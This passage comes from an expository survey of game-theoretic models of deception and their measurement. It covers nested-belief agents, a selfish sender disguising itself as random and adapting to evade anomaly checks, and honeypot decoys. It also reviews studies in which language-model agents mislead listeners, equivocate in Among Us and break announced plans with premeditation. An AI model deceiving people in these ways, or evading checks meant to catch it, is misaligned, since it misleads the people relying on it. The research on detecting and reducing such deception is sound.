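where Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ contains all models of j up to level l − 1. To predict j, agent i solves the models one level down, which rely on the models below them, and the process ends at level 0. With finite levels, many properties of POMDPs carry over. For example, the value function is still piecewise linear and convex. The amount of computation, however, grows quickly with each level.

The table shows the levels for a single car sale in which the seller says whatever pays best. The level-0 buyer treats the seller's word, like the mechanic's test, as a reading that is right 80% of the time.

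| Level | Agent | Expects the other to | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer | Be a reading with 80% accuracy | Buys after "good" |
| 1 | Seller | Buy after "good" | Calls every car good |
| 2 | Buyer | Call every car good | Ignores the word and declines |
| 3 | Seller | Decline whatever the word | Picks either word at random |
| 4 | Buyer | Pick either word at random | Ignores the word and declines |

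From level 2 upwards, no buyer buys, so the result is the same as in the babbling equilibrium. The levels don't always converge like this, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open which equilibria, if any, their solutions lead to.

An agent can also be uncertain about another agent's level. For example, the buyer who thought that half of all sellers were honest and the rest always said "good" can be described as a level-2 buyer with two models of the seller. One is a subintentional model of a seller who tells the truth by habit, and the other is the level-1 seller in the table.

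### Messages as actions

In the original I-POMDP, a message is treated as another observation that depends on what someone did. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Gmytrasiewicz (2020) adds messages explicitly and calls the result a communicative I-POMDP. At each step an agent can act and send a message, choosing both by planning ahead. Messages don't change the physical world, so their value comes entirely from the beliefs they produce and what the agents then do. Saying "good" helps the seller only if it leads the buyer to a belief at which they buy.

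The listener has to judge both how well informed the speaker is and how sincere. Let θ be the speaker's model before it observes o, and θ′ its model afterwards. In simplified form, the listener's update after message m is

Pr(s, θ′ | m) ∝ Pr(m | θ′) Σ Pr(θ′ | o, θ) Pr(o | s, θ) Pr(s, θ)

with the sum over θ and o. The factor Pr(o | s, θ) measures how accurate the speaker's information is, and Pr(m | θ′) measures sincerity. The listener computes the second by assuming that the speaker sends whichever message serves the speaker best.

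A seller's report tells the buyer less when the buyer doubts both the seller's information and the seller's honesty than when the buyer doubts only one. Suppose sellers don't know the condition of their cars and rely on one test each, which is right 80% of the time. If all of them report the result honestly, hearing "good" raises the buyer's belief that the car is good from 0.4 to 0.727. If half report it honestly and half always say "good", the buyer hears "good" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9 when the car is good and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 when it is bad. The buyer's belief then rises only to 0.5, which leaves the buyer indifferent. It was 0.571 when sellers were fully informed and half were honest.

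Interpreting even sincere messages can require nested beliefs, because a statement about what someone knows can rule out possibilities without mentioning them. Gmytrasiewicz uses a well-known puzzle in which Cheryl lists ten possible birthdays: 15, 16 or 19 May, 17 or 18 June, 14 or 16 July, and 14, 15 or 17 August. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the date but knows that Bernard doesn't either. This rules out May and June, because the 19th and the 18th each appear only once and would have given Bernard the answer. Bernard then says that he now knows the date, so the day can't be the 14th, which is possible in both remaining months. Albert says that he now knows it too. He couldn't know if the month were August, which still has two possible dates, so the birthday is 16 July.

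Planning ahead can also keep a speaker honest. In another of Gmytrasiewicz's examples, a friend might tell you that a mild morning is freezing, for the fun of seeing you come out in a winter coat. The joke may not be worth it if the friend expects you to disbelieve them afterwards or take revenge. If you won't meet again, the friend doesn't face these consequences, so you have more reason to check the temperature yourself.

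The recursion ends with agents who take messages literally. A level-0 buyer takes "good" to mean that the car is good, and a level-1 seller can exploit this. Gmytrasiewicz leaves a fuller study of deception to later work, so the paper shows how to represent an insincere speaker but doesn't test how well one would do.

### A deceiver one level up

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one agent reasons more deeply than another in a repeated ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, the sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

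Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1, the level of agents that don't model anyone. There are three kinds of level −1 sender. One picks its offers uniformly at random from the 11 possible shares. The other two are selfish, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. A selfish sender gains 1 − offer − threshold when the receiver accepts, so it starts with offers close to zero. It treats a rejected offer as a lower limit for later offers and an accepted one as an upper limit.

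The level-0 receiver knows these three kinds of sender and works out which one it faces. It rejects low offers from a selfish sender, because rejecting them raises the next offers. It accepts every offer from a random sender, because rejecting would cost it money without affecting later offers.

A level-1 sender can simulate all of this. It is selfish too, but it opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish level −1 sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, a level-1 sender with a threshold of 0.1 keeps 40% more than the receiver expects, and one with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 70% more. Throughout the game, the receiver considers a random sender more likely than a selfish one.

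A run of mean offers doesn't expose the sender, even though the receiver uses Bayes' rule correctly. Under the random model every offer has probability 1/11, so one generous offer followed by eleven mean ones is exactly as likely as any other sequence of twelve offers. Mean offers can still be evidence of a selfish sender, but the opening offer has made selfish senders look improbable, and the level-1 sender can predict how far each cut in the offer will shift the receiver's belief.

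Bayes' rule only compares the models that the receiver starts with, so their probabilities add up to 1 even if all of them fit badly. These models don't include a selfish sender pretending to be random. The receiver can't add one, because it would need to be a level-2 receiver to model a level-1 sender.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver can still detect that none of its models of the sender fits. Alon and colleagues give it two checks to run for each kind of sender after every round.

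One check tests whether the offers look typical of that kind of sender. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from such a sender, compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares the results with the compressed real sequence. Repetitive sequences compress well, so if a sender claims to be random but keeps offering 0.1, its sequence will compress more than the simulated ones. The other check compares the receiver's total earnings with its earnings in simulated games against that kind of sender.

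A real value passes if it isn't too close to either end of the simulated range. With a setting of 0.1, the receiver accepts anything between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and with 0.3, anything between the 30th and 70th. The receiver permanently rules out any type of sender that fails either check, since senders can't change type during the game.

Once the receiver has ruled out every kind of sender, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game it rejects all further offers, which hurts both players. The policy works mainly as a threat, because a level-1 sender can simulate the receiver and so knows in advance which offers would trigger it and how the receiver would then respond.

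The threat makes the game fairer. With the typicality check set to 0.1 and the earnings check to 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's falls by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues also ran the game with 25 combinations of settings. Without the checks, the receiver earns about 0.1 per round against a level-1 sender. When the sender's threshold is 0.1, most combinations improve on this, and the best one doubles it. When the threshold is 0.5, the sender can rarely afford to make offers that pass, so the game usually breaks down early. The receiver then earns less than 0.1 per round unless both checks are set to 0.1. The sender also loses most of its gain.

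The checks lower the receiver's earnings when the sender is random. Even with both settings at 0.1, the receiver's average falls from 0.5 per round to about 0.4. With high settings a false alarm is almost certain, because at a setting of 0.3 each check has about a 60% chance of finding a random sender outside the accepted range of earnings. The receiver gains at most 0.1 per round against a low-threshold deceiver and loses at least 0.1 against a random sender, so it benefits only if deceivers are at least as common as random senders. The checks would help more often if the receiver could ask for an explanation before breaking off the game.

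### How the deceiver adapts

When it faces these checks, the level-1 sender still poses as a random sender but imitates one more carefully. It varies its offers so that the sequence doesn't compress too well, and it includes enough generous ones to keep the receiver's earnings within the expected range. When further generosity would no longer pay, it goes back to stingy offers and lets the alarm end the game. The checks therefore lead the sender to disguise itself better, but doing so costs it money, some of which goes to the receiver.

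In a second game, Alon and colleagues extend the reasoning by one level. The game uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random. The row player may or may not know which one applies, and the column player never knows. The numbers in the tables are the row player's winnings, and the column player loses the same amount.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
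| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The players choose at the same time in each of 12 rounds and learn their winnings only at the end. Suppose the row player knows that Table 1 applies. A row player at level −1 expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays the top row, which averages 2, compared with 2/3 for the bottom row. A column player at level 0 infers that Table 1 applies and chooses the middle column, where it loses nothing.

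A level-1 row player opens with the bottom row instead. The column player concludes that Table 2 applies, chooses the left column and loses 4. In the simulations, this deception earned the row player an average of 7 points more than the column player. But a level-2 column player expects the bluff and chooses the right column, so the row player loses 2. The level-1 row player can't explain this choice and attributes it to random error.

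With anomaly detection, the row player detects that the column player's choices don't fit its model and switches to the row whose worst payoff is highest, which in Table 1 is the top row. An honest player would also choose this row, so the level-2 column player moves to the middle column and both score 0. A player can therefore limit its losses to an opponent that reasons more deeply, without understanding how that opponent exploited it.

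### Decoys for an attacker

A deeper reasoner can also use its advantage defensively. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, model a defender who watches an intruder on a honeypot, a computer set up to be attacked. To find out what the intruder is after, the defender has to keep the intruder busy for long enough.

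The intruder may want to steal private data, tamper with data that a business depends on, or gain permanent access with full privileges. The physical state has 11 variables, which record, for example, which decoys are in place, what privileges the intruder has and whether it has found any data. Two variables take three values and nine take two, which gives 3² × 2⁹ = 4,608 states. The intruder has nine actions, including searching for files, exploiting a weakness and leaving. The defender can add or remove decoy files, introduce weaknesses and give the intruder false information about its privileges.

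The honeypot contains no real data, but the intruder doesn't know this and can't tell a decoy from a real file. It recognizes different kinds of data and expects the computer to hold only one, so if it finds another kind, it suspects a trap and leaves. The defender sees clearly when the intruder touches a decoy but otherwise has only system logs, in which a search for files can look like a search for weaknesses.

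In *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs*, Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2021) model the intruder as a level-0 agent and the defender as a level-1 agent who tracks the intruder's goal and beliefs. They take the attack techniques from a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. They keep the model manageable by storing its probabilities in decision diagrams, which group states that behave alike.

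In the 2020 version, the defender usually starts by giving the intruder false information about its privileges. The intruder's reaction hints at its goal, and the defender then plants a decoy that such an intruder would expect. Shinde and colleagues compared this defender with one that only watched and one that planted every decoy and weakness at the start, using 30 simulated attacks with randomly chosen goals.

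| Defender | Average steps before the intruder left | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | 5.90 | 9 |
| Watches without decoys | 4.30 | 7 |
| All decoys from the start | 3.26 | 5 |

Putting out every decoy did worse than putting out none, because intruders soon found data of the wrong kind. The I-POMDP defender often identified the intruder's goal with near certainty within six steps. The defender that only watched had too little evidence to do so before the intruder left. Shinde and colleagues also ran the I-POMDP defender on a real computer against an automated attacker. The defender again kept the attacker engaged for longer and became nearly certain of its goal, though noisy logs prevented full certainty.

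These results show that choosing decoys in response to the intruder's behaviour works better than either fixed approach, but not how much of the advantage comes from modelling the intruder's beliefs, because neither of the other defenders adapted. The intruders also followed exactly the policies that the defender's model predicted, even on the real computer, and a human intruder might not. A 2024 extension of this work covers attackers with cognitive biases, which relaxes the assumption that the intruder reasons perfectly.

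### Where the levels should stop

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an agent with any finite level of nested beliefs may fail to predict a more sophisticated agent. To be optimal against every opponent, an agent would have to model its opponent's model of it, including this act of modelling. They compare the impossibility of doing this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

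Gmytrasiewicz lets agents choose their level of reasoning as needed, with no fixed limit. But reasoning at a higher level helps only if the model of the other agent is right. A level-2 buyer who assumes every seller is a level-1 liar avoids losing 0.2 per car to such sellers. If the sellers are honest by habit, the same buyer gives up 0.4 per car, while the level-0 buyer who trusts them buys every good car. An agent should therefore consider several lower levels and weight them by how common they are. Alon and colleagues suggest a similar change to their own model, because it assumes the opponent is exactly one level below the agent and so also treats simpler opponents as anomalies.

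The bottom level matters as much as the top one, since every level above is a response to it. The level-1 seller lies if the level-0 buyer takes words literally, but gains nothing by lying if that buyer ignores them. The modeller can check how much the results depend on this choice by replacing the level-0 agent and solving the model again.

### Where the priors come from

An I-POMDP needs a prior over models of the other agent as well as over the physical state. At higher levels, it also needs a prior over what the other agent believes about the first agent. Data about such beliefs is rarely available, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list the choice of priors as an open problem. They mention giving simpler models a higher probability as one option.

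Small changes to these priors can reverse a result. The honeypot results depend on the assumption that intruders don't suspect a trap. When Shinde and colleagues had the defender assume that the intruder saw a 10% chance of decoys, the intruder often left quickly. Similarly, a car buyer should ignore the word "good" if they think a seller has a 30% chance of being honest, but should act on it if they think the chance is 40%.

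Experience can correct a prior only if the prior doesn't rule out what actually happens. Results on learning in repeated games suggest that agents can come close to optimal play if their priors give a positive probability to every course of events that could really occur. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that it is still unclear whether these results apply to I-POMDPs. An agent with a finite level can't easily meet the condition, because it has no models of opponents at its own level or above.

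### When the true opponent is missing from the model

Suppose a buyer considers only two kinds of seller, those who always tell the truth and those who call every car good. A seller with two bad cars admits that the first one is bad. Only a truthful seller could have said this, so the buyer becomes certain that the seller is honest. The seller then calls the second car good, and the buyer buys it and loses 1. When the buyer discovers that the car is bad, neither kind of seller could have made both statements, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

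The obvious repair is to add a model of a seller who picks words at random, which gives every sequence of words some probability. The buyer would then decide that the seller is random and sensibly ignore what the seller says. In the ultimatum game, however, the receiver's list already included a random sender, and the deceiver posed as one because the receiver accepts every offer from a sender it believes is random. Before adding a catch-all model, the modeller should therefore work out how the agent would respond if it believed that model, and whether a deceiver would want that response.

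Removing the random sender from the ultimatum game would not be enough to prevent deception. Alon and colleagues note that a deceiver can imitate any type that the victim treats better than the deceiver's true type.

Anomaly detection is a more general safeguard because it doesn't require a model of the deceiver. But an alarm shows only that the list is incomplete. The cause could be a wrong prior, an opponent who makes more mistakes than expected, or an unexpectedly generous one, since Alon and colleagues' earnings check also flags earnings that are too high. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each model fits, so that the agent could respond to a mild mismatch with caution and refuse all cooperation only when the mismatch is severe.

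## Deciding what counts as deception and measuring it

If an alarm signals that none of the buyer's models fits the seller, a modeller still needs a definition of deception to decide whether the seller has deceived anyone. The definitions in use differ even on whether an ordinary lie counts.

If the buyer knows that half of all sellers are honest, an opportunist who calls a bad car good raises the buyer's belief that it is good from 0.4 to 0.571. The buyer then buys the car and loses 1. Buying whenever a seller says "good" still gains this buyer an average of 0.1 per encounter.

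### False beliefs and who gains from them

Alon and colleagues describe deceivers as misdirecting the beliefs of others for their own benefit. They put this in words, but a modeller could write it as two conditions:

b′(s) < b(s) and u(s, a′) > u(s, a)

Here, s is the true state, b and b′ are the listener's beliefs before and after the message, a and a′ are the listener's best actions under those beliefs, and u is the speaker's payoff. In the example, the buyer's belief in the truth ("bad") falls from 0.6 to 0.429, and the seller gets 1 instead of 0, so the lie counts as deception. If the lie had raised the buyer's belief in "good" only to 0.45, the buyer would still have declined, and the lie would have been a failed attempt at deception.

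These conditions compare the listener's belief after the message with their belief before it. A modeller could instead compare it with what the listener would have believed after an honest message. If the seller had admitted that the car was bad, the listener's belief in "good" would have been 0. The lie therefore raised that belief by 0.571 compared with an honest message, but by only 0.171 compared with the belief before the message. The choice of comparison matters much more for silence than for lies.

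### How far the belief moves

Another approach ignores the speaker's payoff and measures only what happens to the listener's belief. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, define *belief misalignment* as

(1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

where φ lists the true values of k facts (1 for true, 0 for false), b₀ and bₙ are the listener's probabilities for those facts before the conversation and after n utterances by the speaker, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The example has one fact, "the car is good", whose true value is 0. The distance from the truth grows from 0.4 to 0.571, so the lie scores 0.171.

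The average score over all encounters is negative. A seller who calls a good car good scores −0.171, and an honest seller who admits that a car is bad scores −0.4. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives 0.3 × 0.171 − 0.4 × 0.171 − 0.3 × 0.4, or about −0.137. The average can never be positive for a listener with calibrated beliefs, because such a listener's expected distance from the truth is 2b(1 − b), and information can't raise this quantity on average. The modeller therefore has to score encounters or sellers separately to find deception with this measure. Opportunists alone, for example, average 0.034 per car.

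The score also depends on which facts the modeller lists. Hearing "good" lowers the buyer's belief that the seller is honest from 0.5 to 0.286, which is closer to the truth. If the seller's honesty counts as a second fact, the total distance falls from 0.9 to 0.857 and the lie scores −0.043, even though it misled the buyer about the car. A modeller can avoid this cancellation by scoring each fact separately.

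Abdulhai and colleagues compare their measure with an earlier one, *deceptive regret*, which is just the average size of the change in belief. The lie scores 0.171 on deceptive regret, while the honest admission that a car is bad scores 0.4. As they point out, it doesn't distinguish misleading a listener from informing one.

### What the listener loses

Regret in the usual sense is a loss of reward. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, describe an earlier definition of deception as the regret a listener incurs by listening to the speaker. If v is the listener's payoff, the regret from one message is

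v(s, a) − v(s, a′)

The buyer would have declined and received 0 but instead bought and received −1, so the regret is 1, which measures how much this message hurt this buyer. Averaged over encounters with opportunists, the regret is 0.2, which measures how much opportunists hurt the buyers they talk to. Averaged over all encounters, it is −0.1, so buyers do better on average by listening to sellers. All three figures are correct, so a report of deception should say which one it means.

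Regret misses any false belief that costs the listener nothing. Kim and colleagues instead define deception by the observer's beliefs, and their observer need not have a reward. They study an observer who watches an agent and works backwards from its behaviour to its goals, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They distinguish

- *diversionary* deception, in which the observer's conclusion about the goals is wrong in any way;
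- *targeted* deception, in which the observer settles on a particular false set of goals that the deceiver chose;
- *equivocal* deception, in which the observer finds the true goals and a chosen false set equally likely.

In their simulations of network defence, agents produced all three while keeping at least 98% of the reward available without deception.

A car is either good or bad, so any wrong conclusion about it is also the one the seller wants, and diversionary and targeted deception coincide. The opportunist's lie is both, since the buyer now thinks "good" is more likely. Equivocal deception requires a belief of exactly 0.5, which a seller can produce by committing to label two thirds of bad cars "good". But Kim and colleagues' definitions concern an agent's goals, and the lie doesn't deceive the buyer about the seller's goals. After hearing "good", the buyer correctly concludes that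 the seller is probably an opportunist, with probability 0.714.

### What the deceiver intends

None of these formulas asks what the speaker was trying to do. Ward and colleagues (2023) include intention in a definition based on structural causal games. These are influence diagrams with equations that let a modeller work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently or observed something else. In their definition, a speaker deceives a listener about a claim if

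- the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision;
- the listener believes the claim, and the claim is false;
- the speaker doesn't believe the claim.

Ward and colleagues infer belief and intention from behaviour. A listener believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the claim was false. A speaker intended a result if it would have been content with a different policy had the result been guaranteed anyway.

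The buyer buys the car, just as they would if they had seen that it was good, and would have declined if they had seen that it was bad. By this test the buyer believes the car is good, although the probability that it is good is only 0.571. The seller knows the car is bad and would have had no reason to say "good" if the sale had been certain, so the lie is intentional deception. The test doesn't require access to anyone's probabilities, which is useful when an agent doesn't store any. But it requires reliable answers about situations that never arose, and it doesn't distinguish a buyer who thinks the car is good with probability 0.51 from one who thinks so with probability 0.99.

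### Misleading truths, silence and honest mistakes

Lies are the easy case. The definitions diverge more on three other ways in which a buyer can end up with a bad car:

- The seller knows that the car is bad but shows the buyer a genuine favourable report from the mechanic. The buyer treats it as an ordinary test result, and the belief in "good" rises from 0.4 to 0.727.
- The buyer already has a favourable report and a belief of 0.727. The seller knows that the report is wrong and keeps quiet. The buyer wasn't expecting the seller to comment, so the belief stays the same.
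- The seller sincerely thinks the car is good and says so. The buyer can't tell this from the lie and responds in the same way.

| Definition or measure | Lie | Misleading truth | Silence | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| False belief that benefits the speaker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the benefit has to be the purpose |
| Belief misalignment | 0.171 | 0.327 | 0 | 0.171 |
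| Listener's regret | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diversionary deception about the car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Silence scores zero on misalignment and regret because both measures compare the buyer with the same buyer a moment earlier. If the comparison is instead with a buyer whom the seller had told the truth, misalignment is 0.727 and regret is 1. Emmons and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they define interference with another agent's observations. The drawback is that every useful fact an agent withholds then counts against it, so the modeller has to decide which facts the agent should have shared.

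Philosophers also disagree about whether silence can be deception. Abdulhai and colleagues review some writers who count letting someone keep a false belief as deception, and others who require the deceiver to create the belief on purpose. Military theorists routinely count concealment as deception. Liu and colleagues cite the strategists Bell and Whaley, who describe deception as a distortion of perceived reality that works either by "showing the false" or by "hiding the true".

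Diversionary deception includes all four cases because its definition depends only on whether the observer ends up wrong. This suits an engineer designing a decoy, who already knows its purpose. It would be a poor test for accusing a seller of deception, since the seller could be found guilty merely because a buyer reasoned badly.

### The price of deception

A market designer may care less about who deceived whom than about the total damage. In *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception*, Huang and Zhu (2019) study robots that each have a private type, such as a secret destination, which the others never learn for certain. They define the *price of deception* as

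(Σᵢ ηᵢ V̄ᵢ + η₀) / (Σᵢ ηᵢ Vᵢ + η₀)

V̄ᵢ is agent i's expected cost in equilibrium when everyone knows everyone's type, and Vᵢ is the same cost when types are private. The weights ηᵢ add up to 1 and set how much each agent counts, and the constant η₀ keeps the ratio from being negative. Despite the name, a high price is good for the agents, since a value above 1 means that their weighted average cost is lower when types are private.

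In the car sale, costs are gains with the sign reversed. If the buyer knew everything, only good cars would sell, and the buyer and the seller would each gain 0.4 on average. With private types and half the sellers honest, the seller gains 0.7 and the buyer 0.1. The constant η₀ is the largest of these gains, 0.7. With equal weights, the price is (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.4) = 1, because selling a bad car only transfers 1 from the buyer to the seller. The price is (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.5 if only the buyer counts, and 1.25 if the seller has a weight of 0.6. When every seller is an opportunist, trade stops and the price is 0 for any weights.

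In the car sale, a price above 1 always comes at the buyer's expense. But when Huang and Zhu simulated a pursuer chasing an evader with a secret target, they found that deception could sometimes benefit the deceived robot as well as the deceiver.

### Deception in conversations between language models

All the calculations so far use beliefs that the modeller can read off as a list of probabilities. A language model has no such list, so anyone measuring how its beliefs change has to get them in some other way.

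Abdulhai and colleagues had pairs of language models hold conversations in four tasks: persuading a buyer to view a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charitable donation, and bargaining over a set of items. The speaker had the true facts, and the listener was not warned to expect deception. A separate model, which also had the facts, judged each of the speaker's utterances, and another inferred the listener's beliefs from the conversation so far.

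They formally model the listener as a Bayesian who takes each statement about a fact to be true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, this is the buyer who treats sellers as 90% reliable and whose belief rises to 0.857 on hearing "good". The opportunist's lie scores 0.457 on misalignment with that buyer, but 0.171 with a buyer who knows how common liars are. The measure therefore depends on the listener's gullibility as well as the speaker's conduct.

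To see which measure best matches people's judgement, they asked 20 people to rate 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. The table gives the average score in each task, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each measure's correlation with the human ratings.

| Measure | House | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of utterances judged deceptive | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
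| Judge's rating of deceptiveness | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Share of utterances judged false | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Size of belief change | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

Belief misalignment agreed best with people's judgments, but not by much. With only 60 conversations, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from about 0.67 to 0.87. There is stronger evidence that both measures of the listener's beliefs agreed with people's judgments better than any measure based on the speaker's words.

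The measures also rank the tasks differently. Charity appeals have the highest misalignment but one of the lowest shares of deceptive utterances, while bargaining has low misalignment and a high share. Averaged over the tasks, the judge marked about 26% of utterances as deceptive, although nobody had told the models to deceive. The average misalignment of 0.41 that Abdulhai and colleagues report for the models' default behaviour is not a share of utterances. Before scaling, the measure runs from −k/n to k/n, and zero means that the listener ended up no further from the truth. A scaled score therefore shows that listeners were misled only if it is above the value that zero was scaled to.

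Comparisons between models are safer because the models are measured on the same scale. The speakers included versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, all released by 2024, so the absolute figures may not describe current models. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, had no consistent effect. It raised the larger Llama model's misalignment in the house task from 0.20 to 0.67 but lowered the smaller one's misalignment in nutrition advice from 0.44 to 0.13. Abdulhai and colleagues also describe an increase in misalignment in bargaining, but their figures show a fall from 0.33 to 0.16 for one Llama model and no change for the other.

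They then trained the smaller Llama model on the house task with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, using belief misalignment as the penalty.

| Model in the house task | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| After ordinary instruction tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

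Reinforcement learning cut misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. The average task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues say there was no significant sacrifice in performance. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward. Prompting for honesty was unreliable; the larger instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.75 when told to be truthful. The test used the same measure and task as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model would be more honest on other tasks or by another definition.

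Counting only false statements would miss much of the deception by language models. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with copies of Llama 3.2 as the players. In the game, hidden impostors kill crew members and then have to deflect suspicion in conversation. The models deceived mostly through equivocation, meaning vague or hedged statements they could later disown, and rarely told outright falsehoods. Deception became more common under social pressure but had no reliable link to winning.

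### Asking agents for their plans

Intention is harder to observe than belief. To study it, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run groups of five language-model agents for ten rounds in *When Agents Lie*. In each round, every agent states a private plan, makes a public announcement and then acts. When an agent breaks its announcement, they call the deception premeditated if the announcement already differed from the plan.

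In the games where agents broke their word most, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated. But the same model could behave very differently from game to game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% of them in another. Only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches were premeditated in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to bear a cost or everyone loses.

Agents can break an announcement without harming anyone. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, kept ordering expensive meals and earned 2.00 each. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4%, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, which benefited everyone and earned them 2.99 each.

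Shi and colleagues warn that a private plan is text the model generates and may not reflect what produces the model's actions. A plan can also show that a mismatch was deliberate without showing its purpose. To establish intention in Ward and colleagues' sense, an experimenter would have to change the consequences, for instance by making the other players ignore announcements, and see whether the false announcements stopped.

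### Tracking beliefs in Werewolf

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies beliefs in Werewolf, a game like Mafia, by keeping them outside the language model. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves, who kill at night. By day, all the survivors debate and vote someone out. The other six players, the good side, include a seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a witch, who has a poison.

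A separate program keeps each player's beliefs about everyone else's role. After an event such as an accusation, it updates the probability of each role by

logit(b′) = logit(b) + w × d × c

where logit(b) is the logarithm of the odds b/(1 − b), w is the weight of that kind of event, d is the direction in which it points, and c is how credible the observer finds its source. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which also adds evidence to the log-odds. But Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand, so nothing guarantees that the beliefs are calibrated.

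Players saw these beliefs in 200 games. Another 200 games used the same random seeds but had no beliefs in the prompts. The good side won 39% of games with beliefs and 20.5% without. With beliefs, witches tried to poison someone in 11 games rather than 29, and hit an innocent player in 4 rather than 22.

Other results make it doubtful that better beliefs led to better decisions. The good side won 25.3% of games when only it saw beliefs, but 31.3% when only the werewolves saw them. The werewolves already know who their teammates are, so they had little to learn about that from the beliefs, and seeing them should, if anything, have made the werewolves harder to beat. Gao and colleagues therefore report the improvement as an association whose cause they haven't found.

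The players' actions matched the program's top recommendation only about 21% of the time. That average probably understates how much the good side used the beliefs, because for a werewolf, the most likely werewolf is a teammate, and voting against a teammate is rarely a good idea. The match rate was 9% in games where only the werewolves saw beliefs and 37% in games where only the good side did. In the latter games, the good side's beliefs weren't very accurate. The top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random guess among the other eight players.

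A prompt that pressed the players harder to follow the beliefs raised the match only from 25% to 28%. The good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, but with 80 games per version, that difference could be chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the beliefs were often too flat to be worth following, with the top suspect barely ahead of the next.

### A secret that moves

The Werewolf players received their beliefs from a program, whereas Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, asked a language model to state its own beliefs while playing a variant of chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's piece that secretly holds royal status. From the fourth turn, each player can transfer that status to another piece without telling the opponent, and can do so again 15 moves after each transfer. Every turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares most likely to hold the opponent's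 royal piece, with a probability for each. The game's program logged every transfer, so Joshi could check the probabilities after the game.

Most of the evidence concerns one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in 80 games against a simple chess program. The model captured 62 pieces to which it had given a probability of at least one half of being royal, and only one of them was. Its Brier score for captures, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the piece was royal, 0 if not), was 0.1445. Lower is better, and spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces would have scored 0.0203. Four other model configurations did better on such confident captures, ranging from 2 correct out of 14 to 4 out of 8, but the samples are too small to rank most of them.

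Joshi points out that captures are a biased sample because an exposed piece is less likely to be the royal one. But the model's beliefs were still worse than an even spread when Joshi scored every turn from the first turn when the royal piece could have moved. The task may also have been close to impossible, since even a purpose-built tracker couldn't reliably beat an even spread against this opponent. That would explain why the model didn't find the piece, but it wouldn't justify the model's confidence, because an agent that can't know where the piece is should assign a low probability to each possible location.

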